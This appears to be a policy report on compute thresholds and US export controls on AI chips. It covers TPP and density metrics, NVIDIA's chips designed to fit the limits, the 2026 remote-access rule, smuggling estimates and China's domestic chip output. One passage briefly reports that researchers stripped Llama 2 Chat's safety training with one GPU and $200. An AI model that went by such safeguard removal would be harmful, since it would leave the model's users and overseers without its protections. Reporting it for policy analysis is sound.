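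This is a good argument for using compute thresholds as an early warning, but a weaker one for using them for prevention. An ability that is dangerous in absolute terms, such as helping someone design a virus, doesn't become safe because the leading models can do more. The argument also depends on large training runs continuing to produce the best models, which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge could change.

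### Three ways around a threshold

A developer can improve a model's results by spending more compute when people use it. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 20 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

At 10,000 tokens per attempt, all 50 attempts take the 70-billion-parameter model about 7 × 10^16 FLOP, less than a billionth of the 10^26 threshold. The method works only if someone can recognise the right answer, which is easy for a computer program with good tests and much harder for a laboratory recipe. Regulators could find the large data centres needed to serve millions of such users, but a single user needs only a few chips. Sastry and colleagues accept that regulators can't see every copy of a model in use, and consider this a reason to regulate models during development, before anyone can copy them.

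Developers could also divide a training run among several distant sites, each too small to attract attention. In ordinary training, the chips combine their results after every step. For the 70-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits per number, this means sending 140 gigabytes, which takes 19 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A step of V3's training took 20 seconds, so the sites would spend nearly all their time waiting. If each site trained its own copy for 500 steps before they combined results, the exchange would add only about 11% to the training time. However, the copies diverge between exchanges, which can make the final model worse.

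In 2024, Sastry and colleagues considered training across a very large number of scattered machines technically infeasible, but expected better distributed training methods to make detection harder. They added that such projects would still need enormous resources. A month-long run of 10^26 FLOP would need 100,000 chips. If these were divided among ten sites, each would have 10,000 chips and draw about 13 megawatts. With 100 sites, each would have 1,000 chips and draw about 1.3 megawatts, which would be much easier to hide. The developer would still have to get all 100,000 chips, so distributed training weakens oversight based on finding buildings more than oversight based on sales records.

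Small specialised models are the hardest to oversee through chips. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. In the table, 10^23 FLOP is 100 chips running for a month, which would cost about $520,000 at Sastry and colleagues' prices. Many universities could afford that. Changing an existing model can cost even less. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. A separate limit for biological models, like the one in Biden's order, can get honest developers to report their work, but regulators couldn't find dishonest ones by looking for large data centres. Sastry and colleagues agree that these models need other policies, and recommend compute controls mainly for risks from a few very large general models.

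### Would compute controls concentrate power further?

A regulator that controlled compute would have power over a technology that much of the economy may come to depend on. Sastry and colleagues warn that companies could influence the regulator to keep out competitors, and that governments could use the controls to watch or silence their opponents. A central register of chips and their uses would attract spies, and hackers could exploit a remote off switch, as NVIDIA warned in the H20 dispute. Harsh controls could also encourage other countries to build a separate supply chain, leaving regulators with less to control.

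The authors propose to leave out consumer hardware and small projects, collect as little information as possible, and give companies a right to challenge decisions in court. The exemption for small projects is easy to apply today. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips in 2022, so rules for these chips would leave nearly all other computing alone. The exemption could become harder to apply if developers learned to train large models on gaming cards.

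Five companies already own most of the world's AI computing power, so it would be unevenly spread even without controls. How much a rule would concentrate power further depends on what it lets the regulator do. A duty to report large training runs gives officials little beyond information, and could even help them restrain the biggest companies. A veto over training runs would let whoever held it decide which developers could compete. Sastry and colleagues discuss such a veto only as a speculative measure for extreme risks, and note that giving it to several parties might either spread power or let any one of them block useful work.

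## What do export rules restrict, and how do they measure a chip?

American export rules restrict sales to China and some other countries of powerful AI chips, the memory they use and the machines that make them. Since 19 November 2026 they have also restricted renting such chips to Chinese companies through data centres outside China. The main measure of a chip is its peak arithmetic speed, although newer rules count memory bandwidth too.

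The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the export rules and decides who gets a licence. Exports that need a licence can still go ahead if BIS approves them. It refuses almost every application under a "presumption of denial", but may well approve one under "case-by-case review".

Under the foreign direct product rule, US controls also cover certain goods made abroad with American technology, even if they never enter the United States. TSMC's factories use American equipment, so an NVIDIA chip made in Taiwan stays under US control wherever it goes, even as part of a server.

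### Total processing performance and density

BIS scores a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak rate (trillion operations a second) × bit length of the numbers

A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations, and the rate must not assume that the chip skips zeros. For two of NVIDIA's chips, this gives

H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

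Multiplying by the bit length makes the score nearly independent of the number format. The H100 does half as many operations a second with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, so its score is the same for both. If the formats give different scores, BIS uses the highest.

A limit on TPP alone would be easy to get around. If NVIDIA cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 3,958, and a buyer could wire them back together. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. Each quarter would have the same density. The H20 is as large as the H100, but NVIDIA disabled most of its arithmetic capacity, so its density is only 2.9.

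### How NVIDIA designed chips to fit the limits

The first major rule, of 7 October 2022, restricted chips that both scored at least 4,800 and had links that could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. BIS already calculated the score by multiplying speed by bit length. NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links that carried exactly 600 gigabytes a second. NVIDIA cut the link speed to 400, left the computing speed unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800. It made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment and barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence.

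A year later, BIS closed this gap. On 17 October 2023 it released three rules, on chips, chipmaking equipment and blacklisted companies (Akin, *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls on Advanced Semiconductors*, 2023). The chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, dropped the test for links between chips and introduced performance density. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Sellers had to notify BIS before shipping a weaker chip to China if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

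The H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, falls just outside both versions of the lower band. NVIDIA also changed a gaming card, the RTX 4090, whose TPP of about 5,300 was over the limit. The Chinese version, the 4090D, has about 11% fewer arithmetic cores and a TPP just under 4,800.

A company designing chips for a market will build up to the limits the government sets. The 2023 rule set no limit on memory bandwidth, so NVIDIA could give the H20 the fast memory that lets it generate text faster than the H100.

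On 2 December 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists eight new categories of restricted goods and eight revised ones, covering HBM, chipmaking equipment and related software. The test for HBM divides a stack's bandwidth by its area, and stacks above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre need a licence. A typical HBM3 stack carries 819 gigabytes a second on about 120 square millimetres, or nearly 7 per square millimetre, so the limit covered all the HBM then in production. The rule also applied to foreign-made goods, including memory from Samsung and SK hynix. The rule made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own accelerators, but it didn't cover HBM inside a finished processor, so NVIDIA could go on selling the H20.

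### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to control AI chip exports worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, put countries into three tiers. About 18 close allies could buy freely, countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost nothing, and all others had quotas. A typical country in the middle tier could import 790 million TPP over three years, or about 50,000 H100s, with extra allowances for data centres that BIS had approved. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per customer needed no licence. The rule also restricted exports of model weights for the first time, covering private weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

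Most of these duties were to begin on 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies and friendly governments had protested the rule, and that its withdrawal left people unsure which older restrictions still applied.

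A narrower rule from the same week, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), stayed in effect. It requires chip factories to presume that any advanced processor they make for an outside designer is a restricted AI chip. A factory can overcome the presumption if BIS trusts the designer, or if a trusted packaging company confirms that the finished chip is too small to count as one. BIS wanted to stop restricted companies from ordering AI chips through unknown intermediaries.

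### The reversals on the H20 and H200

In April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. This was the first direct limit on the bandwidth of a finished AI chip since BIS dropped its test for link bandwidth. The requirement ended sales at once. In July, the government said it would grant licences for the unchanged chip after all, and in August, NVIDIA agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales.

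On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the much stronger H200 could also be exported to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second still need a licence for China, but BIS now reviews the applications case by case. The table shows which chips fall below both limits.

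| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Case-by-case review for China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Within both limits |
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Within both limits |
| AMD MI325X | 20,920 | 6,000 | Within both limits |
| NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | about 8,000 | Above both |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 140,000 | 19,200 | Above both |

This time BIS set the limits to fit existing chips. The MI325X is only 80 points below the TPP limit, and BIS names it and the H200 as examples of what the policy covers. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, which needed a special licence nine months earlier.

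The seller has to meet several conditions:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States. Exports must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make equally advanced chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau must not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American users.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples in the United States before the chips leave.
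- The buyer must screen its own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users. The applicant must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

Because of the testing requirement, chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China. This lets the US government tax them as imports, and *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post by the data-centre contractor Introl, reports a 25% tariff on them.

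The policy covers only exports from the United States to users inside China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' offices elsewhere, so a Chinese firm had a better chance of a licence for H200s in Beijing than in Kuala Lumpur.

After the Diffusion Rule was withdrawn, many companies doubted that they still needed a licence for such foreign offices. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that they did. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement had applied to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world since November 2023 and had never lapsed. The guidance covered companies that bought chips, but a Chinese company could still rent them.

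### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies have rented a growing amount of computing power in South-East Asia since 2022. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

The government released BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies during the public comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, as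 saying they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the unusual wording as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

The rule depends mainly on who uses the data centre. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

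For H100s or H200s, the threshold works out as

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

With Rubin, it is 86 chips. One of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks scores about 10.1 million, so a customer could rent one rack without a licence but not two.

A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of leading developers. At the speed DeepSeek reported for V3, it would need about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for extra obligations. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low and notes that the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much without a licence. A low limit makes it harder to split a large project into small rentals. BIS also adds up capacity across "linked data centers", sites that share work as a single system. But a Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers might stay within the rule. It could not easily train one large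 model that way, although it could run many copies of a trained one.

### Customers, existing data centres and the exemption

An exporter must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. Failing to ask doesn't exempt the exporter from the rule. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use.

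The checks have to go beyond the first customer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a licence is also needed if a data centre rents chips to, say, a Singaporean firm that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. An exporter may have no practical way to discover this, especially when the Singaporean firm is a customer of a customer.

The duties continue after delivery. If a data centre starts renting more than the threshold to restricted companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, even though the chips haven't moved. The owner or operator then needs a licence, even if somebody else imported the chips. American cloud companies are not exempt.

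Data centres that provided this much computing power before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, a period of 90 days, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide case by case. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS hasn't said what it will consider, or what happens to a data centre that applies in time but gets no answer by the deadline.

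Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and posts, are exempt. BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. The data centre must provide the computing power only for that purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. A company that ranked videos on a cluster by day and trained a language model on it at night would lose the exemption, but the exporter couldn't detect this by looking at the chips or the building.

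### Five more countries

The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever operates the data centre. BIS says the risk that chips will be diverted to forbidden users is higher than normal in these countries. The Legal 500 counts about 45 countries to which exports now need such licences, up from about 40.

Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States don't need these licences, as long as the seller files a monthly report. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the report must list the buyer and its parent, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the number of chips and the date. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one to rent chips totalling more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese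 firm.

BIS can add more countries to the list. It also warns that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or tighten the rules on selling chips to them. The United Arab Emirates gets easier terms: most shipments there need a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve the application, and some named companies don't need one.

Factories anywhere now need a licence to ship a restricted AI chip if BIS has neither approved nor authorised its designer. Designers in the five countries, and in those with older restrictions, also have fewer ways to show that a chip is too weak to be restricted. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption in Israel, whose designers can't qualify as authorised and must already have BIS's individual approval.

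Finally, the rule repeals the Diffusion Rule. This removes the country tiers, the control on model weights and the programme for approved data centres, none of which was ever enforced. BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS used to tell cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such services. Introl reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, but it never became law. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the authority for everything in the new rule.

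The doubts are weaker for new shipments. BIS has long required licences for goods when the seller knows the buyer will use them for a forbidden purpose, and the new rule adds one more such purpose. The doubts are stronger for existing data centres, whose owners may be foreign companies that bought their chips legally and haven't moved them since. WilmerHale finds that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition these owners would violate by continuing to operate without a licence.

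Since 2023, BIS has required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. It now says this requirement always applied when a Chinese company rented more than half of a data centre's computing power from abroad, and it advises anyone who broke the requirement to come forward. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that the 2023 rule never expressly mentioned renting, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's position contestable. Given the earlier advice to cloud companies, it is hard to see how an operator could have known. Even so, BIS's claim puts pressure on operators to report their old contracts, because otherwise they risk a penalty and would have to test the argument in court.

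### The AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts

BIS can loosen its own rules at any time, as it did with the H200. Congress is close to passing two bills that would limit this freedom. A third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way to show their location.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban the sale of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter. Blackwell chips already exceed the January limits, and Trump has said China should not get them, so at first the act would mainly turn current policy into law. It also includes provisions against remote access to chips in overseas data centres. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the White House added such provisions. They could give the November rule the firmer legal basis it seems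 to lack.

The MATCH Act deals with the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies whose companies sell these machines to China, including ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The administration would then have to impose its own controls on foreign companies' sales. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current one would allow servicing with US permission. The permission requirement still matters a great deal because lithography machines need regular maintenance, which a factory can't easily do without the maker's engineers.

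Neither bill was law on 4 December 2026. Eastland cites unnamed people close to the talks, who say that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to add both to the annual defence bill. They say he was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so both bills have a good chance of becoming law. But a year earlier, NVIDIA and the White House got a similar measure removed from that year's defence bill. That measure, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips.

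### Allied and Chinese restrictions

America's allies have mostly restricted chipmaking equipment, since few of them have companies that design leading AI chips. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. Since September 2023, it has also required licences for ASML's best machines of the previous type, and it added two older models a year later. Japan has required licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. Under American rules alone, Chinese factories could still buy from Dutch and Japanese suppliers. The MATCH Act is meant to remove the remaining differences between American and allied rules.

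Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its export blacklist in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies need their government's permission to supply them. In July, Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysian data centres will also have to disclose the GPUs they import and the power they use.

China has responded with controls on raw materials. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in some kinds of chip. On 3 December 2024, the day after the US announced its HBM rule, China banned exports of both to the United States. It suspended the ban for a year in November 2025, during a trade truce between the two countries. China also refines most of the world's rare earths, which are used in the magnets and motors of chipmaking machines, and restricts their export.

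China also restricts purchases of foreign chips. In 2023, it barred operators of important infrastructure from using Micron's products. In 2025, after summoning NVIDIA over the H20, the internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another NVIDIA chip made for China. According to press reports that autumn, new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. A US licence therefore doesn't guarantee a sale. By November 2026, NVIDIA had stopped selling the H200 in China and told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it had earned $2.4 billion there from weaker chips in the three months to October.

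## Have the export controls worked?

The controls have probably held Chinese AI developers back, but nobody knows by how much. Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, and their models are some months behind. The companies have still gathered the equivalent of several million H100s by buying, smuggling, renting and making chips. There is little public evidence on whether the controls have kept AI out of the Chinese military or gained anyone time for safety work.

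### What would count as success?

The US government has not committed to one aim. In January 2026, it reopened H200 sales to China while Congress was considering limits on remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls these "mixed signals".

If the aim is simply to reduce the computing power in China, analysts can test whether the controls have worked by counting chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are really about advanced AI, not semiconductors. On that view, the better test would be how far Chinese models lag. The aim stated in law is military. According to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 commits the United States to restricting goods that would make "a significant contribution to the military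 potential of any other country". Some AI developers say that a lead over China would also give them time to make AI safer. Anthropic also expects a protected lead to make it easier to engage China on safety.

The controls could achieve one of these aims and fail at another. A military project might need only a few hundred chips, and it could get them even if the controls halved China's total supply.

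### Licensed sales

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 H200s and AMD MI325Xs to Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million. A House committee published the figures on 19 November, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD received 31% of the approvals. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it alleges have Chinese military backing. Their listing makes the approvals hard to reconcile with the law's aim, though it doesn't show that the chips would have served the military.

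Far fewer chips arrived than the US had approved. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) says that suppliers had delivered none by May, and that a Commerce official described shipments in July as very few. NVIDIA sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in the quarter to 25 October, before it stopped shipping them. At $25,000 each, that would be about 96,000 chips, or a ninth of the number approved.

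By then, the Chinese government had become the main obstacle. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) repeats a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter mainland China. At the same price, those chips would cost $15 billion, several times the quarter's reported sales, so one of the figures may be wrong, or NVIDIA may not have counted all of the chips as sold.

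### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total at the time. Legal sales of the H20 before the US stopped them in April 2025 came to about 220,000 H100 equivalents, though this measure understates how well the H20 generates text.

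Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first starts from court documents and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents were diverted or missing. Epoch AI reduces this number to allow for false claims and for chips that never reached China, then scales it up for smuggling that nobody noticed:

total smuggled ≈ chips in known cases that reached China ÷ detection rate

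The detection rate is largely a guess. Epoch AI's central value is about 25%, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases brought 130,000 H100 equivalents into China, a 25% rate gives a total of 520,000, close to Epoch AI's central figure of 530,000 for this method. A rate of 10% would give 1.3 million, and 80% about 160,000.

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each handles, and gives 700,000. It follows an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, which put smuggling in 2024 at 140,000 chips (range 20,000 to 800,000). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk also started from that study and reached 452,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. The three estimates agree partly because they share assumptions.

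Two cases make up almost 90% of the quantity in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In the larger one, the Justice Department has indicted several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. Prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million of it reached China, and other passages in the indictment suggest they believe at least half of all the chips did. These allegations were still unproven when Epoch AI published its report in April 2026. The evidence is firmer in a much smaller case, against Hao Global, where a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

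### Megaspeed and the December hearing

The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, it had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs by November 2025, but NVIDIA had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have been in storage or elsewhere outside China, and Epoch AI says that possibly none were smuggled. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* says the Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

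On 3 December 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers with NVIDIA chips were being smuggled into China. He said NVIDIA had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them, according to Reuters' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026). He said NVIDIA had found no proof of smuggling involving Megaspeed but was still investigating. He also said Megaspeed had blocked some of NVIDIA's checks and NVIDIA had since stopped selling to it, according to the Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026).

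Huang's statement matters because he runs the company that sells most of the chips, but he gave no estimate of how many reached China. Senator Elizabeth Warren went further in her opening remarks, accusing Huang of having lied about smuggling and saying that Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). These were accusations, made when the committee had only begun its inquiry.

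Senators also asked about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which he had not disclosed to NVIDIA's board. The relationship could have affected how strictly NVIDIA treated a customer. US officials have linked the executive to Chinese intelligence. China denies this, and Huang said he did not believe she was a spy or that he had given her sensitive information.

KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) cites an unnamed source who says the Justice Department has sent NVIDIA subpoenas but doesn't regard it as a target. Huang told the senators that NVIDIA now requires customers to use software that tracks its chips.

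### Rented chips abroad

In one of several estimates, the Institute for Progress forecast that rented chips would supply up to a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the institute expects rented chips to provide about 1 million of China's 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026, and 2.8 million of 8.8 million by the end of 2027.

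ChinaTalk's current estimate is about a fifth. The estimate was over a third in April, and it fell because ChinaTalk built a new model of China's supply. Rented chips are more important for training because many are in large clusters. ChinaTalk estimates they provide a third of the computing power China can use for its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100 equivalents.

The total is also uncertain. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips from every source and got about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. A second analyst reached the same number from the demand for AI services, but this is a weak check because the result depends heavily on the share of chips assumed to be working at any moment. According to ChinaTalk, the analyst started with a need for 558,000 H100 equivalents and assumed a share of 20%. At 10%, the total would be 5.6 million, and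 at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The analyst considered that whole range plausible.

Enforcement could still make a large difference, because the rented chips are in only a few places. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. ChinaTalk believes the main customer at two of them is ByteDance, which could claim the exemption for recommender systems. ChinaTalk calculates that, by the end of 2028, each 10% of China's rented computing that the rule stops would delay Chinese developers' access to a given amount of computing power by slightly more than a month. A six-month delay, the figure in the article's title, would therefore require stopping about half.

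### Chips made in China

Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The table's 2025 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026), and its 2026 figures from the research firm IDC, as reported in The Standard. Figures marked "about" are calculated from market shares.

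| Maker | Shipped in China, 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 2,200,000 | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | about 141,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 83,000 | about 60,000 |

NVIDIA's 2026 figure is puzzling because, according to Tom's Hardware, the company officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese customers in those six months. IDC did not say which products it counted or whether they included smuggled ones.

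Counting chips also makes Huawei look stronger than it is. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT with NVIDIA's GB300. The NVIDIA chip has about twice the memory and memory bandwidth, and about five times the arithmetic speed. Cunningham estimates that it generates text about three times as fast and trains models eight to ten times as fast. The gap is smaller for generating text because that depends mostly on memory, and larger for training because Huawei's clusters lose more time to communication and failures.

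Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026. Feith cites a lower estimate by the Institute for Progress, 1 to 2%, but this compares Huawei with all American companies combined. If NVIDIA's share of the American total is the same as its share of worldwide shipments in the second quarter, 62.5%, Huawei's output would be 1.4 to 3.7% of NVIDIA's, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate.

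Fabrication is one limit. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a CNAS estimate that only 26% of the chips SMIC makes with its 7-nanometre process work, compared with 90% at TSMC. For chips of the same size, SMIC would need about three and a half times as many wafers as TSMC to make the same number of working chips.

Memory is currently the tighter limit. In *這回不卡EUV*, 陳 reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese buyers want 4.2 million domestic accelerators in 2026 but will get only 2.6 million, mainly because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce. Epoch AI expects that if Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM, its output will stay at around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028.

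Huawei has relied heavily on foreign parts. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory* (2025) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC. China had also stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's chips. Samsung shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month between when the US announced its restrictions and when they took effect. SemiAnalysis expected the memory to run out by the end of 2025. Huawei's output kept rising in 2026, so the stockpile must have lasted longer than expected or Huawei found other memory.

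Chinese chips can already train a large model. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 of them. The model uses about 48 billion parameters per token and learned from 35 trillion tokens, so the training took roughly

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10^25 FLOP

This is the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Cunningham finds the claim technically plausible, though nobody outside the company has verified it, and ranks the model below the leading ones.

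### How far behind are Chinese developers?

According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to 4,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation chips. DeepSeek also has NVIDIA chips, and Cunningham writes that DeepSeek and its Chinese rival Moonshot still seem to reserve their NVIDIA chips for their most important training runs.

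The licence applications are probably better evidence of a shortage. In six months, companies sought 3.4 million chips for China, which together would have more computing power than ChinaTalk estimated the whole country had in April. Some companies may have asked for more than they needed because they expected BIS to refuse part of the request. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in South-East Asia, but BIS returned those applications without a decision.

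The United States' lead over China is much smaller in models than in computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has 16 times as much computing power for training, but that its best models are only about 6.5 months ahead. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports the institute's explanation that the hardware advantage alone would imply a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation (training a model on another model's answers) closes roughly half of that gap.

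A 16-fold advantage is worth only 13 months because developers' resources grow so fast. If their effective training compute, counting better algorithms as extra compute, grows by a factor of r each year, the time to catch up is

t = ln 16 ÷ ln r

A lead of 13 months corresponds to r ≈ 13. If growth slowed to sixfold a year, the same advantage would give a lead of about 19 months.

Other measurements give different results. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. By the usual formula for such ratings, users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. But a joint US-UK assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was significantly worse than the newest American models at cyber tasks. Recorded Future (2025) put the general gap at three to six months in May 2025, so there is no clear sign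 that it has narrowed since.

### Do the controls help China's chipmakers?

In August 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, valued the Chinese market at $50 billion for the company. He said that China has about half the world's AI researchers, and that American hardware should support the country's AI developers so that American technology becomes the global standard (Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025)). If those developers write their software for Huawei's chips, they may not return to NVIDIA even if the controls end.

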